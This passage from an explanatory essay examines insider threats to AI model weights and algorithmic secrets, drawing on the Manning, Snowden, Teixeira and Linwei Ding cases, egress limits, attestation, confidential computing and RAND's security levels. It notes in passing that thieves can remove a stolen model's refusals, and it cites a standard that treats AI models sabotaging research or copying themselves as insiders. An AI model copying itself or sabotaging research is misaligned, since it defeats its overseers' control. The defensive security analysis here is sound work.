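Manning's cables were tiny by comparison. If the 250,000 cables averaged 1,000 words, they came to about 1.5 gigabytes, roughly a seven-hundredth of the example model. (This is an estimate from the number of cables, not a confirmed size.)

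| Material | Approximate size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 pages of plain text | 6 megabytes | Half a second | 48 seconds |
| 250,000 cables | 1.5 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Example model | 1.05 terabytes | 23 hours | 97 days |

(The table assumes 3,000 characters to a page and six to a word.)

An egress limit takes advantage of this difference by capping how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. A limit of 1 megabit a second would not have hindered Manning, who spent 13 days copying the cables anyway. It would give a company three months to notice somebody sending out the example model. In May 2025, Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary. It expected eventually to set them low enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would struggle to get the weights out before anyone noticed.

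A company can't set the limit below what its customers need. If each answer reaches its user at 200 characters a second, a connection of 1 megabit per second can carry about 600 answers at once, and a large data centre may have to send many more. Raising the limit gives the company less time to react if someone is copying out the weights.

An egress limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the data out, because it only restricts network traffic. A terabyte fits on a drive the size of a phone. Manning carried her discs out in her pocket, and the 50 terabytes that prosecutors accused Harold Martin of keeping at home is as much data as 47 copies of the example model. The size of the weights therefore greatly lowers the risk from a remote administrator, but barely lowers the risk from a technician who replaces drives. Against the technician, a company has to rely on locked racks, an exact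 count of its drives and encryption of the data on them.

### Half a model is worth little

Stealing even part of an archive can be damaging, because a single document may be enough to do harm. WikiLeaks published the cable about Iceland within hours of receiving it, about two months before Manning sent the rest. If the Army had caught Manning halfway through, it might still have lost 125,000 cables. Half a model is usually useless, because the network needs all its layers to produce each word of an answer. A company that cuts off a transfer of weights halfway has therefore probably prevented nearly all the harm. This lowers the risk from operations staff, provided somebody is watching during the transfer.

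*AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that training a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, data and engineering, and that a thief who gets the whole weights file gets the model's abilities without doing the research.

Every site that runs a model needs a complete copy of its weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising weights in the memory of AI chips, points out that companies run their models on rented chips, in shared data centres and across many regions. The weights stay the same through millions of requests, so a thief has plenty of time to steal them. Each new site exposes the full weights to another group of technicians and administrators, much as each new SIPRNet connection exposed the cables to more people.

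### Who could use stolen weights

Teixeira's friends on Discord could read his documents as soon as he posted them, but few chat groups could run a model as large as the example model. If each AI chip has 100 gigabytes of memory, just holding the model takes 11 chips, and somebody has to know how to make them work together.

This rules out some impulsive thieves, but it would not stop a foreign government or a rival AI company, which already has the chips and engineers. A technician who steals weights also doesn't have to run the model himself if he can sell the weights to someone who will.

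It is less clear how much a buyer would pay. *CloakLM* suggests that a competitor could serve a stolen model to customers at almost no extra cost. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, is more sceptical. He assumes that if a thief sold access to an unreleased model, the developer would release its best model and charge less than the thief, because large companies can run models more cheaply.

Undercutting a thief does not help if he wants the model for cyberattacks or weapons. Once he has the weights, he can avoid the developer's filters. Sella Nevo, a RAND researcher who studies the theft of weights, pointed out in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* that a thief can also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

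### No way to get them back

Nobody can recall a document or a set of weights once other people have copies. Both lose some of their value with time. Manning argued that war reports went stale within days, and a stolen model will fall behind newer ones, but the model loses only its competitive edge. If it could find flaws in hospital software at the time of the theft, it can still find them two years later unless someone has fixed them.

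A government that loses a document can sometimes limit the damage by changing a code or moving an informant, but a developer can't change a stolen copy of a model's weights. This makes each theft of weights more serious, though it doesn't make operations staff more likely to steal them.

### Why someone would take them

Manning and Snowden said they wanted to inform the public, and prosecutors said Teixeira wanted to impress his friends. Model weights are poorly suited to either purpose. Reading them would not show whether a company has misled anyone, so an employee who wanted to expose misconduct would take emails and test results. Someone who wants to show off a secret model needs only a login, as the Discord group with access to Mythos Preview showed. Someone who believes everyone should have powerful AI might still publish the weights.

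People who work for a foreign state or want money are the more likely to steal model weights. They are more like the spies in the two Defense Department studies than like the three leakers. Fewer operations staff will be tempted to take weights than to leak documents, but anyone who takes weights will have a strong reason to hide it. If a technician sold a model to a foreign intelligence service, the developer might never find out.

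### What insiders have taken from AI companies

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, whom Google hired in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. His job required access to confidential material about Google's chips and the systems that coordinate them. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google had restricted the secrets he took to employees whose duties related to them, so Ding had access under a need-to-know rule.

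Prosecutors alleged that Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Less than a month after the uploads began, the head of a Chinese start-up emailed him about a job as its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. He later founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. In one document, the company wrote of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

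Google logged file transfers and used software and analysts to look for suspicious ones. It noticed when Ding uploaded more files from China on 2 December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted his copies. Google did not find the earlier uploads until around 29 December, when it learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive and reviewed his network history. By then the first upload was 19 months old. A colleague had also been scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China. As in the three government cases, the computers had recorded the evidence, and a co-worker's favour had helped to hide what was going on.

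In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Trial evidence showed that he had taken more than 2,000 pages, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He let the theft convictions stand, and on 1 September he sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

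The Justice Department is appealing the judge's decision on espionage, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

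According to the ruling quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That helped Ding in court, but it is not reassuring that Google took more than a year and a half to discover the first uploads in such a disorganised theft.

Ding took descriptions of chips, data-centre software and networking equipment. None of the seven categories of trade secrets in the indictment was model weights. Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar accusation in August 2025, when it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. It alleged that he had copied confidential documents to a personal device before leaving for OpenAI, and that he had admitted it. Li had broad access because he was one of about 20 early engineers on xAI's Grok model, according to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging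 he stole trade secrets* (2025). He did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

In a dispute about hardware rather than AI models, Apple and OpenAI accuse each other of benefiting from files about unreleased devices that departing employees took. Apple sued first, according to Information Age's *Apple sues OpenAI for allegedly stealing trade secrets* (2026), and OpenAI replied that it had no interest in other companies' secrets. The News International's *OpenAI vs. Apple* reports that OpenAI has since made its own accusation, which Apple says the evidence does not support.

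*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and that there are probably many similar cases that are not public. The known cases suggest that insiders take documents, often on their way to another job. They are weaker evidence that weights are safe, because far fewer people can reach the weights and a company can sue only over thefts it has discovered.

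### Training methods are more like classified documents

An AI company's knowledge of how to train its models resembles a classified archive much more closely than its model weights do. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), calls this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. It is spread across code, documents, messages and researchers' memories. Some of it would fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation.

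An egress limit gives research notes almost no protection. As plain text, the 2,000 pages that Ding took would pass through a limit of 1 megabit per second in less than a minute. A single page can be valuable without the rest, and an expert can use it just by reading it. Researchers also need access to one another's notes, because they build on one another's results.

A leading AI company's research notes may be worth as much as a model. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate still held, a company whose methods were two years behind would need about eight times as much computing power to get the same result. Stealing the leader's notes could close part of that gap, though the company would still need people who understood them.

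Banerjee thinks stolen weights would reveal the model's architecture but not much else about the research behind it. He makes an exception for a model trained on the company's internal documents, because a thief could ask the model what those documents said.

The RAND study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing the knowledge so that few people or computers hold all of it. This is the need-to-know principle, and it has the same drawbacks. At the two highest of the study's five security levels, a company might need isolated buildings, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Researchers who cannot see each other's work will also miss things, as the agencies did before September 2001. Compartments still do not stop people from talking, and the experts RAND consulted thought that recruiting insiders and exploiting lapses by staff were highly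 feasible even for the least capable attackers.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges that security for algorithmic secrets is probably more neglected than security for model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could reasonably protect its weights strongly and its algorithmic secrets much less, if it believes attackers are more likely to go after the weights. But the operations staff who maintain its file servers, code repositories and chat systems would then be in much the same position as Snowden, who could open the shared area where NSA analysts kept their documents.

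### If nobody needs to read the weights

There is a good argument that the government's experience has little relevance to model weights. Intelligence is useful only if people read it, and Manning could not have done her job without the Iraq war reports. On this view, the government leaked because it had to give so many people access. An AI company doesn't have to give many people access to its weights, since nobody learns anything by reading a trillion numbers. Servers need the weights to produce answers for customers, but hardly any person does. A company could in principle serve a billion people while letting almost no one open the file.

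The argument holds for Manning, but much less for Snowden and Teixeira, whose technical work did not require them to read intelligence. They could read it anyway because the systems they maintained did not block them. Similarly, a rule that administrators have no need to see model weights will not keep administrators from seeing them unless the machines enforce it.

Developers also give more people access to the weights than the argument assumes. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that collecting data and training a large model takes many teams, so many people end up with access to the weights. The company has a team that continuously reviews who has access and how they use it, and looks for access it can remove. This suggests that the number of people with access does not stay small by itself.

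## Can staff run a system without being able to read what it holds?

Snowden could search his colleagues' drives because the rights he needed to keep the NSA's servers running also let him read what was on them. Commercial data centres often have the same problem. *Security Model*, a paper the AI company Cohere wrote for its business customers, says that the company supplying the hardware for an ordinary rented server can read anything in the machine's memory. A server needs a usable copy of a model's weights in memory to run the model, so whoever administers the server can in principle copy them.

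After Teixeira's leak, the Air Force Inspector General wrote that IT specialists need access to a system but not to the intelligence on it. Hardware can now enforce much of that separation, though less reliably during emergencies. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the servers behind the company's AI features, explains that administrators usually get very broad rights during an outage and that limiting how they use those rights is exceptionally difficult. An administrator who backs up a failing server may copy private data by accident, and one who volunteered for the job to steal data would look just as helpful.

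### Separating the two rights

As a first protection, the developer encrypts the weights before sending them to a data centre, so anyone who steals a drive gets only scrambled data. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes an encrypted model as inert until it reaches a machine that has passed a check. But the server needs the key to run the model, and an administrator who finds the key there can decrypt the weights.

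The developer therefore keeps the key in a separate system and releases it only after remote attestation, a check on the server's hardware and software. As the server starts, it computes a number from each piece of software it loads, and any change to the software changes the number. A security chip signs these numbers with a secret built into the hardware. The system holding the key compares them with the numbers for approved software and sends the key only if they match. If an administrator has added a program that copies memory, the numbers don't match and the server doesn't get the key.

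Once the server has the key, it decrypts the weights, and confidential computing has to protect them while they are in use. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says a modern processor can encrypt all the memory of a virtual machine (a software-defined computer that runs on shared hardware), so the cloud company's own software cannot read it. The weights also pass through the memory of the AI chips, or accelerators, so that memory needs protection too.

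An administrator who could log in might still use the approved software to retrieve the weights, so the safest designs have no login. Staff get a short list of maintenance commands that return none of the system's content. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommended that the protected software output only the model's answers.

The people who write the approved software could still leak the weights. If one of them can add a line of code that sends the weights out, attestation will certify the altered version once it is on the approved list. RAND therefore wanted at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, with no way for one person to force a change through. For companies that face foreign intelligence services, it added a delay of at least 24 hours, so that colleagues have time to notice and block a malicious change.

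All this greatly shrinks the group a company has to trust but doesn't eliminate it. The people who can sign software or edit the approved list become more dangerous than anyone in the data centre.

### Replacing a failed server

Suppose a server fails in a data centre that a cloud company runs for an AI developer. The repair described here combines measures from RAND, Apple and the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). No company is publicly known to use all of these measures.

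The cloud company learns from an automatic report which machine has stopped. On Apple's servers, only the kinds of report that Apple specified in advance can leave the machine, because a general log might contain private data.

Under the draft standard, someone with the developer's highest internal clearance must escort a technician throughout her time in the secure area and log what she does, and two authorised people must be present in the area. Under RAND's stricter levels, she must also leave her phone and laptop outside.

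A technician at the rack can touch everything, including the cables, drives and chips. When she switches off a server and pulls it out, its drives hold only encrypted weights, and the key has never left the protected part of the processor. If she stole a drive, she would have a terabyte of data she could not read. The developer should still count the drives, because a software error might have written something to one of them unencrypted.

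A technician replacing a server can't substitute a machine of her own, because the key system would reject it. Apple photographs the components of each server in high resolution before sealing it. When the server arrives at the data centre, several Apple teams check it again while an outside observer watches. Apple issues the certificate that the server needs only after these checks. Once the technician plugs in the replacement, its identity and software must be authenticated before it can decrypt anything.

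Making another copy of the weights also requires approval. RAND recommended that this come from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. They can approve a fixed number of copies in advance, so staff could presumably replace a failed server without a new approval. None of the approvers has to be in the building, and the technician has no say in the decision.

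If the new server doesn't start, she cannot log in to find out why, but she can swap parts or send it back. She could also damage it, or attack the hardware of a neighbouring server that is still running, which is the main reason for the escort. Auditors who visited the NSA's data centres found two-person control at the doors but unlocked racks inside. An escort who stays at the door would leave much the same gap.

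### What outsiders have checked

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has used such a design, the Nitro System, since 2017. AWS says that nobody can log in to a Nitro server or read a customer's data in its memory, and that even the most privileged staff can maintain the servers only through a limited set of commands that the system records.

In late 2022, AWS hired the security firm NCC Group to examine these claims, and NCC Group published its report the following May (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). The firm found "no gaps" in the design that would compromise the claims (quoted in Liguori, *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*). Liguori works for AWS, which paid for the review. The review also covered only the architecture, so it cannot establish that every server matches the design. The review is still better evidence than most companies offer,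 because NCC Group published its report and explained how it had tested each claim.

Nitro protects customers from Amazon's staff, but an AI developer that rents the servers would still have to protect the weights from its own administrators. AWS offers another feature for this, Nitro Enclaves, which keeps selected data away from the customer's own operators.

Apple built Private Cloud Compute to protect what users type, but the same barriers could also protect model weights. iPhones send data only to servers whose software is in a public log, and Apple promised to publish all of that software within 90 days of logging it. Apple also pays researchers who find flaws, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

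The security firm Trail of Bits praised much of the design but wrote in *PCC* (2024) that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the keys behind it. This matters less when a developer is protecting its own weights on its own hardware, but on somebody else's hardware it has to trust whoever holds the keys, usually a chipmaker or the cloud company.

Apple is extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres and Nvidia's accelerators, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. For parts that could leak user data, it requires attestation from at least two independent suppliers, so that one compromised supplier cannot get a bad machine accepted as trustworthy. It also keeps a permanent record of every server in the fleet. This is the closest published parallel to an AI developer storing its model weights at a partner's site, but Apple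 was still phasing in the full protections during a preview over the summer.

Apple has good reasons for not relying on confidential computing alone. In 2024 RAND found that confidential computing on accelerators was not ready for large-scale use and did not protect against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues reported in March 2026 that vendors still did not claim their commercial products could stop physical attacks. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory protection and software checks both depended on the server's main processor, so a flaw in that processor could expose the accelerator too. Thiergart and colleagues also found that current products could not prevent someone from leaking data by combining several operations that were each permitted on their own.

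A remote administrator would struggle to exploit some of these weaknesses, but a technician beside the machine might not. Confidential computing is therefore weakest against people with physical access, whom an egress limit also fails to stop. Better chips will take years, because designers have to build in the protections before manufacture.

It is unclear how far AI developers use these methods for their own weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles and risks, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the approach as a way to protect both weights and users' data. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) describes the work as a research collaboration on the design of such a system. These publications show serious interest, but they don't establish that Claude runs this way at every site. The forum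 post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services like Apple's by mid-2027.

### RAND's five security levels

The 2024 RAND report also introduced the five security levels that AI companies and their critics now use. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 people, including security staff from AI companies and government specialists. They defined each level by the strongest attacker a company could probably stop, then listed the measures they thought this would take. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

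| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the advice on insiders and copies |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Record who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Keep weights on servers, not laptops, and track the copies |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, corporate spies and disgruntled employees | Keep a few centrally managed copies and cap the number of people with access |
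| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Use confidential computing and let nobody near the servers without further approval |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Supervise everyone and isolate all weights not serving customers |

SL2 does not protect against insiders, and RAND warned that they were one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. For SL3, it advised companies to stop giving people the weights file. Most researchers would use software that runs the model and returns results without exposing the weights. Up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights, with a tight limit on how much data came out. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly in an isolated room, and no more than 20 could make copies. Nobody would have permanent access.

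These caps do little to limit access unless the company also prevents the staff who administer its systems from reading what those systems hold. If a developer approved 50 researchers but another 2,000 operations staff had privileged access to servers with readable weights in memory, at least 2,050 people would have access to the weights.

The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought so large a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. They disagreed more about SL4 and SL5 than about the lower levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. The caps are therefore informed guesses, and the figure of 50 is not based on an experiment.

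The case for fewer copies is stronger. As RAND noted, a thief can ignore a well-protected copy if there is a poorly protected one elsewhere. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press coverage of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed case of weight theft, presumably because it did not count these leaks as thefts. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers at AI companies still sometimes keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, a practice RAND ruled out at SL2.

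### How close developers are to the higher levels

RAND's researchers wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Sella Nevo, who led the work, has since called in IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for a national effort to reach SL5. RAND's study of algorithmic insights uses the same five-level security scale.

The most detailed successor is the draft by Thiergart and colleagues. They belong to a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it. According to MATS, a research training programme, the group is now building mock data centres with leading AI companies.

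Under the draft, a company would keep its most capable models on a network with no outside connections. It would store the weights in even more isolated areas, where nobody could write code interactively and every program would have to be tested and signed before it ran. The draft also counts AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves as a kind of insider.

This would suit a company that mainly uses its best models for its own research, which is the case the task force has in mind. It would help much less with an inference fleet, which has to serve customers over the internet. RAND had already concluded that companies needed new hardware to serve the public at SL5, and it suspected that a standard cloud service could not meet SL4. So the sites with the most operations staff are the hardest to bring up to the higher security levels.

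No public list shows which security level each developer has reached, and according to the FAR.AI talk, companies do not state their levels. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard sounds like RAND's SL3, but they differ on insiders. SL3 should stop disgruntled employees, including those with access to the weights, while Anthropic's standard does not cover employees with that access. So Anthropic, which has made the most detailed public claims, does not claim to meet SL3 for the kind of threat that Manning, Snowden and Teixeira represent.

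### Sites, contractors and somewhere to report

Security technology at headquarters does not protect weights at a site that lacks it. The Defense Department had software that could have reported Manning's copying, but did not have it in Iraq. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding every site on the protected network, including remote offices, to the same rules. They also propose that contractors pass the security requirements on to their subcontractors, and that companies look into suppliers four or five steps away. Passing requirements down such a chain by contract is much easier than finding out whether the last firm has locked its server racks.

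Companies also need to vet the people who work at those sites. The draft sorts jobs, including those of outside developers, into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a long questionnaire modelled on the government's clearance form, and people in the most sensitive jobs also have interviews. The company repeats the checks every 13 to 18 months, depending on the job. RAND recommended repeating them every six months for people with access to weights.

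A private company cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting would be enough against foreign intelligence services, and they leave open whether companies will need official help. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that AI companies hire security officers who know how to judge clearance cases, and that the government give companies unclassified information about how foreign states target their staff. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira all passed government vetting, so a company that matched it would still need the other controls.

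Staff who notice something wrong need someone to tell other than their own manager, because a manager may keep it quiet, as Teixeira's supervisors did. RAND recommended that companies tell employees whom to contact about suspected illegitimate access, including someone outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior official is involved. A contractor's technician needs an outside contact even more, because her manager may worry about losing the customer. She should be able to report directly to the AI developer, which can compare her account with its own records.

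### What narrower access costs

AWS concedes that its staff cannot diagnose some rare faults on a Nitro server because nobody can log in. They have to work with the customer to reproduce the problem on separate test hardware. AWS considers this a good tradeoff and says it has to test its systems more thoroughly as a result. An AI company with a large customer offline may be tempted to add an emergency login, which would restore the staff access the design was meant to remove. Apple decided to have no such login, even for severe outages.

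Restricting access to the weights also slows research. RAND noted that popular tools for debugging models and for interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, need full access to the weights. Some of that research is meant to make models safer. Companies can build restricted tools for it, but researchers must then predict what they will want to examine or wait for someone to approve a new program.

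The checks on staff are intrusive. Under the draft standard, people in sensitive jobs would have to report foreign contacts and travel and accept limits on outside work, and those in the most sensitive jobs would face restrictions even after leaving. Companies would also monitor how staff use computers. The US government guidance on which the draft builds recommends using personnel records to spot warning signs such as repeated conflicts with colleagues. Most people flagged this way will have done nothing wrong, and the guidance itself warns that the practice could raise significant privacy concerns.

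If staff could run systems without being able to read what they hold, companies might need less of this scrutiny. A company has less reason to ask a technician about her holidays if she cannot read the weights. It would still have to look closely at the few people who can sign software or approve copies, but a small group is easier to pay well and to consult about the rules.

Limits on what staff can read may hurt whistleblowers more than other staff. Encrypting the weights hardly affects them, but a company worried about spies may also restrict the emails and test results that could show misconduct. At SL4, RAND advised companies to treat details of their weight security as sensitive and to hide some monitoring systems from most employees. This secrecy makes sense against a thief, but an employee would also find it harder to prove that a company's security was worse than it claimed. A company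 could copy into its own rules the protection for lawful whistleblowing in President Obama's 2011 order.

Outside evaluators face a similar difficulty, because some need to study a model's internal workings, but at SL4 RAND would never give third parties access to the weights. They could instead send their own code to the developer's servers and receive a limited amount of output, much as RAND proposed for the developer's researchers. They would then depend on the developer to run the right model and report the results truthfully. Attestation could help, since a server that can prove to its owner which software it is running could also prove this to an evaluator.
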